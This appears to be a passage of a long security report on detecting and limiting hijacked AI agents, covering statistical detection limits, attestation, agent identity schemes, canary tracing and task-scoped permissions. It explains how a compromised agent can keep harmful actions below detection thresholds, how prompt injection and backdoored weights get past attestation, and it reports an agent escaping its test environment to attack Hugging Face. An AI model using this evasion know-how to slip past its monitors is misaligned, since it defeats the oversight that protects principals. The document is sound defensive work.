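In 2,500 normal actions, the agent makes 125 payments, give or take 11. The attacker adds about 11 more. An excess that large happens by chance far too often for a detector to flag it and still keep false alarms at 0.1%.

The same formulas limit the defender much less when the change is large. On day 1 of the earlier example, the difference was about 0.07 nats per action, and the ceiling no longer limits detection after 28 actions. That day's 30 payments are more than six standard deviations above normal if the agent's actions are independent, so a better detector than the example's would have caught the change.

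Any difference between an imitator and its principal, however small, can be detected with enough samples. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, against the claim that AI-written text will become undetectable. One post may reveal little about whether a social media account is a bot, but an investigator can collect hundreds. If the distance between the human and machine distributions is $\delta$ for one sample, they estimate that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples, so a distance of 0.05 would take about 400.

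An attacker can respond by taking fewer harmful actions. Bash and colleagues prove a square-root law, by which the radio operator can hide a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ uses of the channel. *Covert Communication over Noisy Channels* (Bloch, 2015) explains that unusual symbols are indistinguishable from statistical noise as long as there are no more than about $\sqrt{n}$ of them, and the same reasoning applies to agents. An attacker with four times as many actions to hide among can therefore add about twice as many harmful ones at the same risk of detection. The number of harmful actions can keep growing, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. This constrains an attacker who needs thousands of small thefts more than one who needs a single large payment or one leaked document, because a single act may be over before any evidence has accumulated.

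An agent's actions are not independent, although the argument so far assumes they are. For example, an agent that opens an invoice will probably write a ledger entry next. Pinsker's inequality still applies to the record as a whole, but the record's relative entropy can be smaller or larger than $n$ times the figure for one action. If each job sets off ten nearly identical actions, 2,500 actions may contain little more evidence than 250 independent ones. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes an extension of Chakraborty and colleagues' result to dependent samples, in which the number of samples needed depends on how they fall into independent groups. Dependence can also help the defender. If an imitator performs the right mix of actions in the wrong order, checking each action separately will reveal nothing, but checking the sequence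 may expose it. TraceAegis relied on this to catch every attack that used a new sequence of tool calls against the purchasing agent.

### Actions that never occur in normal work

An important exception is an attack that requires an action with zero probability under $P$. A detector that raises an alarm only at that action has no false alarms and catches every record in which the action appears, even if the rest of the imitation is flawless. In this case $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite, so Pinsker's inequality gives no ceiling.

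Kinds of action that never occur in normal work also expose the attacker sooner. If they make up 5% of a compromised agent's actions, 60 independent actions have a 95% chance of including at least one. Chakraborty and colleagues' estimate of 400 samples for the same distance fits an agent that differs only by small changes in how often it takes many ordinary actions.

For the square-root law to hold, Bloch has to rule this case out by assuming absolute continuity. If the sender's signal can produce something that noise never produces, the sender can't hide any bits. Bloch also rules out the opposite case, in which the listener receives exactly the same thing whether or not anyone is sending, and the number of hidden bits could grow in proportion to $n$. Much of the dispute about compromised agents is over which of these two cases they resemble. Those who expect misuse to leave a trace are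 in effect making an empirical assumption that harm requires some action outside $P$, or at least very rare under it.

*Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors* offers some evidence for the bet, drawn from older attacks on ordinary programs. Every set of intrusion data in its experiments contained many short sequences that never appeared in normal data, and an imitator would have to hide all of them. This indicates how much work the attacker has to do, but doesn't show that the work is impossible.

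The exception is also harder to use than it looks, because a detector has only the account's history, not $P$ itself. By a common rule of thumb, an event that has not occurred in $n$ independent trials may still have a probability as high as $3/n$. If the accounts agent has taken 36,000 actions in 180 days and never paid a new payee, that probability is 1 in 12,000 per action, or one new payee every 60 days. An alarm at each new payee could then be false about six times a year for this agent alone. A company might well accept that rate, but the alarm wouldn't prove theft. Schnell makes the same point about essays. To be certain that an AI wrote a text, one has to believe that no human could have, which for ordinary prose is "an audacious claim."

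The defender can be more confident when an action is absent from the agent's history because a rule forbids it, rather than because the agent isn't in the habit of doing it. If the principal has forbidden payments to anyone outside a fixed list, an attempt to pay someone else is a violation regardless of the agent's history.

### Judging intent from the record

The argument so far concerns how often a detector is right. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about individual actions. It examines whether an outsider can tell a post an agent produced on its own from one its human operator directed. The study looks at Moltbook, a social network where every user is an AI agent and humans take part only by configuring their agents in private.

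Zerhoudi and colleagues give each post a hidden variable $z$, which is 0 if the agent acted on its own and 1 if a human directed it. An outsider sees the text, the time, the community, the votes and the replies. They conjecture that nobody can identify $z$ for a single post from these observations, and they argue for this by construction. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, an operator could instead have told an agent to write about that topic, in the style of that community, at about that time. Both histories lead to the same observations because the outsider never sees the instruction.

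Their construction also works for hijacking, though their paper isn't about it. For nearly any action in an agent's log, such as a $4,000 payment to a new supplier, one can think of a legitimate private instruction that would have produced it. So even a complete log doesn't show where an action came from, as Li pointed out about computing clusters. An investigator has to ask the principal, or find out what the agent was told and what it had read.

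This result is weaker than the term "non-identifiable" suggests. If some private instruction could have produced the same post, the two distributions overlap at that post and certainty is impossible, but one explanation may still be much more likely than the other. Principals rarely order a transfer that empties the account, and thieves often do, so such a transfer is good evidence of theft even though a principal could have ordered it. In the terms used above, the construction shows that total variation is less than 1, but not that it is close to 0.

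Zerhoudi and colleagues describe some exceptions themselves. If an agent reacts to news faster than a human could write and send an instruction, it probably acted on its own, but a slow reaction doesn't show whether a human was involved. Timing is little help against prompt injection, because the agent can follow a planted instruction just as quickly. Some posts also leak information about the operator, and automated searches found credentials, locations, operators' identities or other private details in 26.8% of posts. The conjecture also assumes that the observer can't see how the agent was configured. That assumption fits a bank that receives payment orders from a customer's agent, but it fits the company running the agent much less well, since the company can keep a record of the agent's instructions and everything the agent reads. AlignmentCheck, the monitor that compares actions with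 the user's request, depends on having such a record.

Their other caveat is that populations of agents may differ even when nobody can classify any individual post. They collected 370,737 posts by 46,872 agents from Moltbook's first 12 days and ranked the agents by five signals, including a verified email address and a reputation score. The top 40% were active in an average of 2.31 communities, and the bottom 40% in 1.15. Nobody knew which agents had humans directing them, so the comparison doesn't establish why the groups differed. Similarly, if a company's thousand agents doubled their payments to new payees in a week, the company would have grounds to investigate without knowing which payments were fraudulent.

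### Attackers don't know P exactly

An attacker has to work from an estimate of normal behavior, and how good that estimate could be in practice is a separate question. But small errors add little to the risk of detection per action because, as Bash and colleagues note, relative entropy near zero grows with the square of the mismatch. An attacker who halves the mismatch can take about four times as many actions at the same risk.

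A hijacked agent also has less to imitate than a human intruder, since it can keep doing its real job. If a share $\varepsilon$ of its actions is harmful and the rest are genuine, the total variation distance from normal behavior for one action is at most $\varepsilon$, however strange the harmful ones are. This protection weakens as the record gets longer, because a longer record is more likely to include a harmful action. The attacker then needs that action to look ordinary, which takes much less knowledge than reproducing the principal's whole routine.

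Defenders don't know $P$ exactly either, because they estimate it from a limited history of work that keeps changing. Bloch cites research on situations in which a sender may beat the square-root law, such as when the listener knows the noise imperfectly or is unsure when the transmission takes place.

Garland examines the case where the assessor has no baseline for the individual. In Garland's illustrative example, 10% of students write in a way that is within 0.05 of AI output. A tool that catches 80% of AI-written essays must then flag at least 75% of the essays those students write themselves, or 7.5% of all honest essays. The closest equivalent in a company is a new agent without a history, which the detector can only compare with other agents. If the company also requires a low false-alarm rate for every agent, an imitator only needs to resemble the agent whose normal work is closest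 to the attack.

### Features the attacker can't see

A better objection is that defenders may record things the attacker doesn't know about. $P$ and $Q$ are distributions over what the detector records, so the limit depends on what is recorded. Adding a feature can increase the total variation but never reduce it. An attacker who has matched the timing and mix of an agent's actions may still fail to match a feature known only to the security team.

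Cao and colleagues' experiments suggest how much this can matter. They had AI agents write programs for several tasks, along with checks to detect failures, and then changed the environment so that some of the programs failed. In the arcade game Seaquest, the checks missed 52% of the failures. The programs' records contained the evidence, but the checks didn't use it. When the researchers added checks on randomly chosen relations between the recorded variables, the share of missed failures fell from 51% with one added relation to under 4% with 32.

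Nobody in these experiments was trying to hide a failure, so an attacker could well be harder to detect than a broken program. Broad monitors also raised many false alarms. A general monitor built from records of normal runs missed only 5% of the Seaquest failures, but it raised an alarm in 69% of the cases where the environment had changed and the program still worked. When the researchers asked for a monitor with broad coverage, it missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.75% of normal episodes. More features can make a detector better, but someone still has to work out which differences matter.

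Keeping the detector secret doesn't help against an imitation that is good in every respect. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) uses low relative entropy as its standard for a stealthy attack, partly because that standard doesn't depend on which detector the defender chose. The most useful hidden features are therefore those the attacker can't control even after learning about them. An agent can make a payment for a fictitious delivery look routine, but it can't easily get the warehouse to record that the goods arrived.

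A defender can also change the situation and observe the response. Schnell points out that an examiner who asks questions is not limited to the overlap in a finished text, because well-chosen questions can make the two distributions overlap less. Liebald and colleagues' faked database errors are an example. The limit still holds, but for the new pair of distributions.

### How close do imitators come?

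The mathematics does not determine how far any actual attacker is from normal, but test results give a lower bound. The same limit implies that the total variation is at least the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The detector in *Whetstones* caught the paper's adaptive malware 93% of the time with 3.84% false alarms, so that malware was at least 0.89 away from normal. By this measure, it imitated normal activity poorly despite its improved timing, although a later variant completed its tasks without being caught.

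Liebald and colleagues' simulated imitator came closer. If normal and imitated blocks were equally common, the ordinary detector's error rate of 42.7% implies a distance of at least 0.15. The distance could have been much larger, because the detector may have made poor use of its records. Garland similarly warns, in a discussion of essays, that a classifier's failure to tell two groups apart doesn't prove that they are close, unless there is reason to think the classifier is nearly the best possible.

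## The case for attesting the agent separately from its user

When an accounts agent asks a bank to make a payment, its token shows that a customer logged in and delegated access, but not which program is using that access now or whether an attacker has altered that program. Supporters of attestation also want signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software the agent is running. Altered software would then fail the check even if it imitated the principal's habits perfectly.

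OAuth is the standard protocol for delegating access to an account. In *Agent Identity Framework*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif (2026) argues that OAuth identifies the application an agent runs in but not the agent making decisions inside it. Sharif proposes giving each running agent an identity distinct from its principal's. A company could then revoke one agent without logging its principal out or stopping the principal's other agents. It could also keep separate behavioral baselines for the agent and its principal.

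But an agent can have its own name and key and still run altered software. Showing that the software is intact also requires remote attestation.

### How remote attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, has the IETF's consensus and describes a procedure with three main roles. The attester is the machine that has to prove its state, the verifier checks the proof, and the relying party is the service that decides what to allow. For the accounts agent, the attester is the server it runs on and the relying party is the bank. The verifier could be the bank itself or a service it trusts.

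1. **Measurement.** A protected part of the attester computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. This can happen in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the computer, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the agent. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so altered software can't erase the evidence against itself.
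2. **Fresh challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
3. **Signed evidence.** The protected part signs the measurements and the nonce with a key that the agent can't read. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it contains the wrong nonce.
4. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, typically relying on the manufacturer's word that the key belongs to genuine hardware. It then compares the measurements with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software.
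5. **Decision.** The verifier signs a result. The relying party applies its own rules to that result and may allow the payment, refuse it or give the agent reduced access.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester collects a result from the verifier and shows it to any number of services. In the "background-check" model, each service receives the evidence and forwards it to a verifier. A passport avoids repeated verification, but it may be out of date when the agent presents it.

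The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may save the measured values at startup and sign them much later. If an attacker changes the agent in memory after startup, the machine can still produce a freshly signed measurement that no longer matches the running agent.

### Joining the agent's key to the user's delegation

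Attestation identifies software, but not the person it works for, so the bank also needs a delegation token. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), another IETF draft, uses one that identifies the user in a field called "sub" and the agent in a field called "act". When the agent hands part of the job to another agent, a token service issues a replacement token with updated context but leaves those two fields unchanged, so the last service in the chain can still identify who started the job and through which agent. This version of the draft was set to expire on 23 November 2026.

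A cryptographic key can link the token to the measured software. Confidential Computing Summit's *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a talk by an advocate of hardware attestation, describes a design in which the agent presents its evidence at startup and a governance service checks the measurement before issuing any identity or credential. The service then releases the agent's secrets only to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that other software on the machine can't read. The talk also proposes tying OAuth tokens to a key held in that environment.

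The accounts agent's token would record that Alice delegated the access, that the agent is using it, and that the token is valid only with a signature from a particular key. The bank sends a challenge, and the agent signs it together with the payment order. If only the approved software can use the key, a valid signature connects Alice's permission to that software. Much of this is still a proposal. According to the talk, no standard yet covers hardware-backed proof of an agent's code, and identities tied to trusted execution environments don't exist at scale.

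### What the Prove-Transform-Verify draft proves

*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) applies remote attestation to an agent's model and policy. In one example, a hospital wants evidence that an approved model produced a diagnosis under an approved policy, without exposing patient records or the model's internals.

The relying party first sends a nonce and, optionally, its policy requirements. In the "prove" phase, the agent produces a proof on its own machine, using a hash of the model and its metadata. In the "transform" phase, it sends the proof but not the underlying data. In the "verify" phase, another system checks the proof. The agent can send ordinary attestation evidence in routine cases, but in more sensitive ones it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Damodaran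 gives the example of proving that the hash of the agent's configuration matches the value recorded at enrollment. A security chip ties the proof to a particular agent.

Damodaran reports, only as an illustration, that a prototype took about 187 milliseconds to generate a proof and less than 5 to check it. That would be fast enough for a check before each payment.

It is less clear how much the proof establishes. In one place, Damodaran says it shows that the agent executed a task correctly on an authorized model. This claims much more than that the hashes match, because it covers the computation as well as the files, and the draft doesn't specify how to prove it. It is safer to interpret the proof as showing only that the hashes match.

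Damodaran wants these checks repeated at "exercise time", when the agent is about to use its authority. For high-stakes work, the relying party should be able to demand a new attestation for each authorization decision instead of relying on one from enrollment. The draft recommends accepting only timestamps at most 300 seconds old. The bank would challenge the accounts agent before a payment, even if it had passed a check that morning.

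The draft also draws a line between two questions. "Identity binding integrity" concerns whether this is the enrolled agent and whether the relying party can trust the signer to hold its key. "Behavioral continuity" concerns whether the agent still behaves within its attested limits after its context has changed. PTV addresses only the first. Damodaran lists several problems it does not detect:

- changes in behavior after the agent compresses or summarizes its context
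- replacement or fine-tuning of the model's weights after enrollment
- changes in behavior caused by prompt injection or by accumulated corruption of the agent's state

When an agent's behavior has drifted, Damodaran warns, a valid attestation is "a false signal of behavioral identity continuity."

Replaced weights are a surprising item on this list, because the protocol has an error code for a model whose hash is not approved. The likely explanation is that the hash can be out of date even when the signature is recent. A deployment that keeps presenting the hash from enrollment would not notice a replacement, but one that hashes the weights each time it loads them would.

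PTV messages have an optional "behavior fingerprint" field, which could in principle hold something like a baseline. The draft lets each deployment decide what the field contains and gives no rules for checking it. Damodaran posted the first version of the proposal on 31 March 2026 and a revised version on 5 April, which expired on 7 October.

### Agent identity in payments and standards bodies

Most other schemes identify the agent without measuring its software. Sharif's draft centers on an "agent passport", a signed credential that names the agent, its principal, its public key and the authority that issued it. The agent signs every action. Before carrying out a request, a service checks the passport and its revocation status, the agent's trust level, the service's own policy, and limits such as a spending cap. It can also refuse an agent that has permission but has recently behaved oddly.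 Sharif includes code attestation as a separate layer, but the passport itself identifies the software only by a version number, which is the issuer's claim, not a measurement.

The card networks want merchants to be able to tell approved shopping agents from other automated traffic. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that an approved agent signs its request to a merchant, who checks the signature with the agent's public key. Merchants make that check against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent also indicates whether it is there to browse or buy and whether its user already has an account with the merchant, and it can include payment details.

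A valid signature shows that a request is authentic and unaltered, but it doesn't show the same of the agent, since an altered agent that still has its key can produce valid signatures. Visa nonetheless describes a valid signature as ensuring that the request, "and thus the agent", is authentic and unaltered.

*Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can transact on its network. Each agent pays with "agentic tokens", credentials that make its transactions traceable. Merchants can check agents through their content delivery network, without installing new code. They can also receive the cart's contents, the transaction limit and how long that limit is valid. This information overlaps with the signed mandates that other payment schemes use. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* says both card schemes are built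 on signed requests that merchants can verify and attackers can't replay.

These checks matter more as agents make more choices. In Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, a coffee shop's agent finds suppliers of photography, text and web hosting. A signature can confirm that the shop's registered agent placed the orders, but not whether something on a supplier's website hijacked the agent first.

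The American standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to help companies tell agents from humans and link each agent to the user who delegated to it. They ask whether companies should tie an agent's identity to specific hardware or software, but don't take a position. The project's first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, the agents a bank or merchant would most need to check.

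The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), a description of a November conference session. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that companies in a separate NIST consultation agreed that the agency's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), summarizes the comments and is still open to more.

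| Scheme | What it establishes | Measures the agent's software? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTV | The enrolled agent, its model and its policy | Yes | Draft expired 7 October |
| Sharif's framework | The agent, its principal and its issuer | Optional | Informational draft, valid until 27 February 2027 |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved | Not in Visa's description of the core check | Specification and sample code available |
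| Mastercard Agent Pay | An agent that Mastercard has registered | Not in Mastercard's description of the framework | Framework available to merchants |
| NIST project | The agent and the user who delegated to it | Open question | Taking comments; demonstration planned |

### Five attacks on an attested agent

Suppose the accounts agent's token works only with a key in protected hardware, and the bank demands fresh attestation evidence before every payment. Attestation would still catch only some of the ways an attacker could use the agent.

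| Attack | Caught? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker copies the token and uses it from another machine | Yes | The other machine can't produce the required signature |
| The attacker replaces the agent program | Yes, if the hardware measures the new program | Its hash is not on the approved list |
| The attacker changes the agent's settings | Only if the measurement includes them | The program's own hash is unchanged |
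| An unaltered agent reads planted content | No | Nothing that the hardware measures has changed |
| The approved weights contain a hidden trigger | No | The approved hash is the hash of the tampered weights |

The signed requests in the card schemes also stop an attacker who has copied the token but not the key. Sharif would let less critical agents keep their keys in ordinary memory, where someone who controls the machine may be able to copy them. Protected hardware makes copying much harder, but an attacker on the agent's own machine could still get the agent to sign requests.

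Whether attestation detects a replaced program depends on when the hardware last measured the program and who controls the list of approved programs. A check made at startup may miss changes that an attacker later makes to the running program in memory. If an attacker gets malicious code into an official update, that code may be approved with the rest of the update.

The Confidential Computing Summit talk cites a malicious software package that rewrote the settings of Claude Code, a coding agent, so that login tokens passed through the attacker. Measuring only the program would not have shown the change. If the measurement also includes the settings, the company has to approve a new hash whenever someone adds a tool or edits the agent's instructions. An agent's saved memory is even harder to verify because it changes in ordinary use and has no fixed value to compare.

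The talk gives the example of a €0.01 bank transfer whose memo field contained planted instructions that hijacked a banking agent. The speaker first says the proposed design makes this attack impossible, because hardware protects the path by which context reaches the agent, but an appendix concedes that prompt injection still works on an attested agent. The appendix is right, because a protected path still delivers the memo exactly as its sender wrote it, including the instructions.

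A matching hash shows that the weights are the ones the company approved, but not that they are safe. If someone planted a hidden trigger during training, the approved weights will pass every later check with the trigger intact. Further training may not remove it, since *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites an attack on models that survives a common form of safety training. Once somebody discovers the trigger, attestation lets the company look up which agents run those weights and cut them off.

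The measured hash gives the bank a new feature to monitor. As long as the approved list is current, normal work never produces an unapproved hash, so the bank can catch a replaced program without false alarms. The hash does not help detect planted content or hidden triggers, because they leave it unchanged.

The survey states a broader theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack at another. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a monitor of tool calls can catch an attack that began in an email. But it does fit attestation, which covers only the components it measures.

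### Receipts for actions and proof of inputs

One response is to record what the agent did as well as what it was. Damodaran would combine PTV with a signed record of who authorized the work and a receipt for each action with external effects. Sharif suggests such a receipt could contain the agent's identifier, the time, hashes of the request and response, and a link to the previous receipt. The links are meant to expose edits to old entries.

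Sharif's draft describes the link between receipts in two ways, and only the first works properly. In some passages, each receipt contains a hash of the whole previous receipt, so changing an old entry means rewriting every later one. In others, the receipt contains a hash of only the previous request and response. Someone with access to the log could then change an old request by rewriting just that receipt and the next one, because the later links don't depend on the change. Even a sound chain needs an outside witness to store its latest hash periodically, or an attacker could rebuild the whole log.

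Receipts are useful after an incident, but they don't detect one in progress. Sharif accepts that they don't prove anyone authorized an action or that the principal intended it. An investigator still needs the text the agent read, because a hash can verify a copy of that text but can't recover it.

A second response is to attest the inputs too. Booth and colleagues want to track where prompts and data come from, so that a company's rules can take the source into account. The Confidential Computing Summit talk proposes that tool servers prove their own integrity before an agent uses them. This would help against fake or altered servers, but it would require a large change in current practice. In April 2026, Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing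 or replay protection.

A trustworthy server can also deliver untrustworthy content. A bank's genuine server can truthfully certify that a transfer arrived with a particular memo, even if the memo contains an attack. Knowing the source helps only if the system uses that knowledge, for example by enforcing a rule that text from a memo can never start a payment. The talk also concludes with fixed rules that limit even a hijacked agent.

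### Tracing an agent to its owner

A third response traces harm back to the account behind the agent that caused it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face could not tell from the attack traffic that the agent was OpenAI's. The connection became clear only when the two investigations came together.

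Their method uses the fact that many agents send what they read to a model on a vendor's servers. The vendor knows which account made each request but can't see what the agent did in the world, while the victim sees the harm but not the account. An authorized body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, can connect the two:

1. It places a distinctive signal, which Chocron and colleagues call a canary, in something the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it.
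2. It gives the vendor the signal and a narrow time window.
3. The vendor searches its own logs for sessions that contain the signal and returns a ranked list of matches, or acts on the accounts itself.

If the agent's owner isn't trying to hide, the signal can be a made-up reference code. In the tests, the vendor recovered every code placed in a conversation or, during hacking exercises, in server responses. However, ordinary processing of web pages sometimes removed a code before the model received it. If the owner may rewrite incoming text, Chocron and colleagues instead use a combination of properties such as topic, tone and page layout. The vendor counts a session as a match if it contains enough of them.

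| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The rewriting in the third column came from an adversary who knew the full list of possible properties but not which ones the authority had chosen. In related tests, such rewriting also made agents worse at their tasks, and the method relies mainly on this loss of performance to deter adversaries.

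The last column matters at a large vendor. If 10,000 conversations are active during the time window, a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 false matches alongside the one correct match. With more properties and a stricter threshold, the rate falls to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search finds only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the output as a list for investigators to review. They recommend that only authorized parties make requests, that vendors keep an auditable record, and that someone review each case before acting.

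Unlike attestation, tracing needs no cooperation from the agent or its owner. But the authority has to place its signal where the agent will read it, the vendor has to keep logs, and the method doesn't cover agents whose owners run the model themselves. If the agent is compromised, tracing also leads to the account of its owner, who is another victim, rather than to the attacker. The vendor can stop the agent and warn the owner, whose records may help identify the attacker.

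### Privacy, hardware makers and excluded agents

Attestation evidence is meant to show what a machine is running, but Birkholz and colleagues warn that it can help attackers target weak firmware and may contain personal information. An agent passport also carries the principal's name with each action, so services could track one person's agent by comparing records. Some designs reveal less by using zero-knowledge proofs to hide the configuration. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* also lists work on Direct Anonymous Attestation, which lets a device prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without showing which one it is. These methods can't hide the principal from every service, since a bank, for example, has to know whose account to debit.

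Relying on hardware also means relying on its maker. An attacker who compromises the process that puts signing keys into chips can forge evidence. The chips also have flaws. The Confidential Computing Summit talk cites CacheWarp, an attack that could take over a virtual machine protected by AMD's technology. The speaker argues that hardware failures are easier to manage because each one leads to a published vulnerability, a patch and a new attestation, but this holds only after somebody has found and published the flaw. Until then, the verifier accepts false evidence as genuine. Each large cloud provider also has its own form of attestation, and the talk identifies no portable way to tie an agent's identity to attestation across them.

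Exclusion mainly harms people who build or modify their own agents. Fourez presents blocking untrusted traffic as a benefit to merchants, which it is, but it also blocks harmless agents that nobody has registered. Visa's first specifications apply to its own network, so a developer may need approval from several organizations, although Visa has committed to working with standards bodies. In Sharif's scheme, anyone can issue a passport to their own agent, but it stays at the lowest trust level. A merchant could still let such an agent browse and ask its user to confirm any purchase. This would fit Birkholz and colleagues' suggestion of reduced access as one option for systems that can't prove their state.

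## The case for limiting the delegated task

A baseline can show that an action is normal for the user, and attestation can show that the approved software took it, but neither shows that anyone asked for it. When the hijacked agent in Li's example reads project B's data during a task on project A, both checks may pass, because the researcher often works on project B and nobody has altered the agent. Supporters of task limits would therefore have the principal state the task, give the agent only the access that task needs, and have software outside the agent refuse everything else. Even a perfect imitation of the principal would then not help an attacker whose aim lies outside the task.

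### What existing controls check

Li compares six controls that computing centers already use or could use.

| Control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Who the user is | Whether the user or planted text prompted the action |
| File permissions and network zones | Which resources the account may use | Whether the current task needs them |
| Scheduler records and quotas | How much computing the account used | Whether the user asked for it |
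| Separation between users | That users can't reach each other's files or processes | Redirection within one user's own session |
| Monitoring of files and network traffic | Data moving through the channels it covers | Data leaving inside an approved request, such as one to a language model |
| Logs of each agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether the action followed from the task |

Li would keep all six, since they still limit how much an attacker can reach. But investigators can't use them to reconstruct the task after an incident unless the agent's software recorded the task at the time and linked each action to it.

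### Li's proposed requirements

Li's main proposal is task-scoped authority, where the software running the agent would separate what the current task needs from everything else the account can reach. An agent debugging project A would get that project's logs and scripts, but a request for project B's files would fail, even though the researcher is allowed to open them.

Li also wants all text to keep a label showing its source when it enters the agent's context, so that a user's instruction can be distinguished from a log file or another agent's message. The center can't just withhold untrusted text, because a debugging agent has to read the error log. As with the bank memo, the labels help only if the software enforces a rule, such as never letting text from a log extend the task.

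Controls on outgoing data would also cover requests to the language model, and they would be useful even without attackers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks that involved no attack, in areas such as customer support and office work. No agent was fully correct and fully safe on all 12 tasks.

Finally, monitoring should connect related actions by different agents. One agent might write a file, another read protected data, and a third send material to an approved model. Each step looks ordinary in that agent's own log. Li's other requirements include checks on tool descriptions and a cap on how much of the user's computing allocation a redirected agent can use.

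Li planned a benchmark, TaskBound, to test such measures. Each scenario would pair a user's task with an explicit policy and a fixed rule for deciding whether the agent broke it. The benchmark would test whether the agent finishes its work, whether planted content redirects it, and whether a defense makes the work impractical. Li's paper has no results from TaskBound, and the benchmark does not appear to have been released by early December 2026.

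Limited evidence comes from *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), which compared an agent with broad permissions to the same agent with permissions that a researcher had written for each task. It tested one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on six tasks, with two runs per task in each condition. When the agent's material contained planted instructions, the benchmark flagged successful attacks less often under the narrow permissions, by 58.3 percentage points when paired runs shared their steps until they diverged and by 33.3 points when each run was independent. The 95% intervals are 25 to 92 points and 8 to 67 points, respectively, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The agent also did poorly at the tasks, which makes the result harder to interpret.

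### Signed limits on data access

Limits work only if the agent can't change them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in hotel-management software, where one user may run several hotels. In the usual design, the agent names a hotel and the server checks whether the user may see its records. A hijacked agent can therefore read the records of every hotel the user has access to.

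Baig and colleagues prevent the agent from choosing which hotels to query by giving it tools with no field for naming one. The server reads the permitted hotels from a token that the login service has signed, and applies that limit to every database query. The agent can't widen the limit without the login service's private key, even if a planted instruction tells it to.

Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. The user could see three hotels but was working on one. In one test, the agent received an ordinary-sounding request for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. Under the usual design, agents tried to get those figures in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied them every time. A real manager might make the same request, so Baig and colleagues regard this as a question of authority that a detector can't settle.

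In 56 trials where the tools had no field for naming a hotel, no request for another hotel succeeded through the tools. Agents still got another hotel's data by other means in 12 of those trials, because the test version did not protect the permitted scope cryptographically. The live server, which requires signed tokens, rejected all seven kinds of missing, invalid or altered credentials that Baig and colleagues tried.

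An instruction to stay with one hotel also worked in all 33 trials of the comparison request. The true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, and the result depends on the model. When Baig and colleagues used cruder planted commands under the usual design, Claude leaked data in none of 26 trials, an older GPT model in 18 of 36, and Gemini in 27 of 36. A company that relied on the model's judgment could lose its protection by switching models.

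The signed token limits the agent to data the user may see, but not to data the current task requires, as Baig and colleagues acknowledge. A hijacked agent working for a manager of 20 hotels could still read the records of all 20. The login service would have to issue a narrower token for each job to provide the task-scoped authority that Li wants.

The trials also showed that logs can attribute actions to the wrong agent. Some calls arrived with credentials from a different trial, and the log attributed them to that trial. As a result, one agent that had stayed within its limits appeared to have obeyed a planted command. Baig and colleagues note that most production logs also identify actors by their credentials. A behavioral detector that relies on such a log could flag the victim and add the attacker's actions to the victim's baseline.

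### Signed mandates for payments

Payments are easier to limit than research or office work, because an order already states the item, price and payee. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorized an agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker. It requires other parties to use ordinary code to check what the agent presents, even if they use language models for other work.

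AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out how a purchase works when the user is absent:

1. **Draft.** The agent writes two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate limits what it may buy and where, and the Payment Mandate limits how it may pay.
2. **Approval.** A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run, shows the drafts to the user. It verifies the user's identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates. They include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. The user can then leave.
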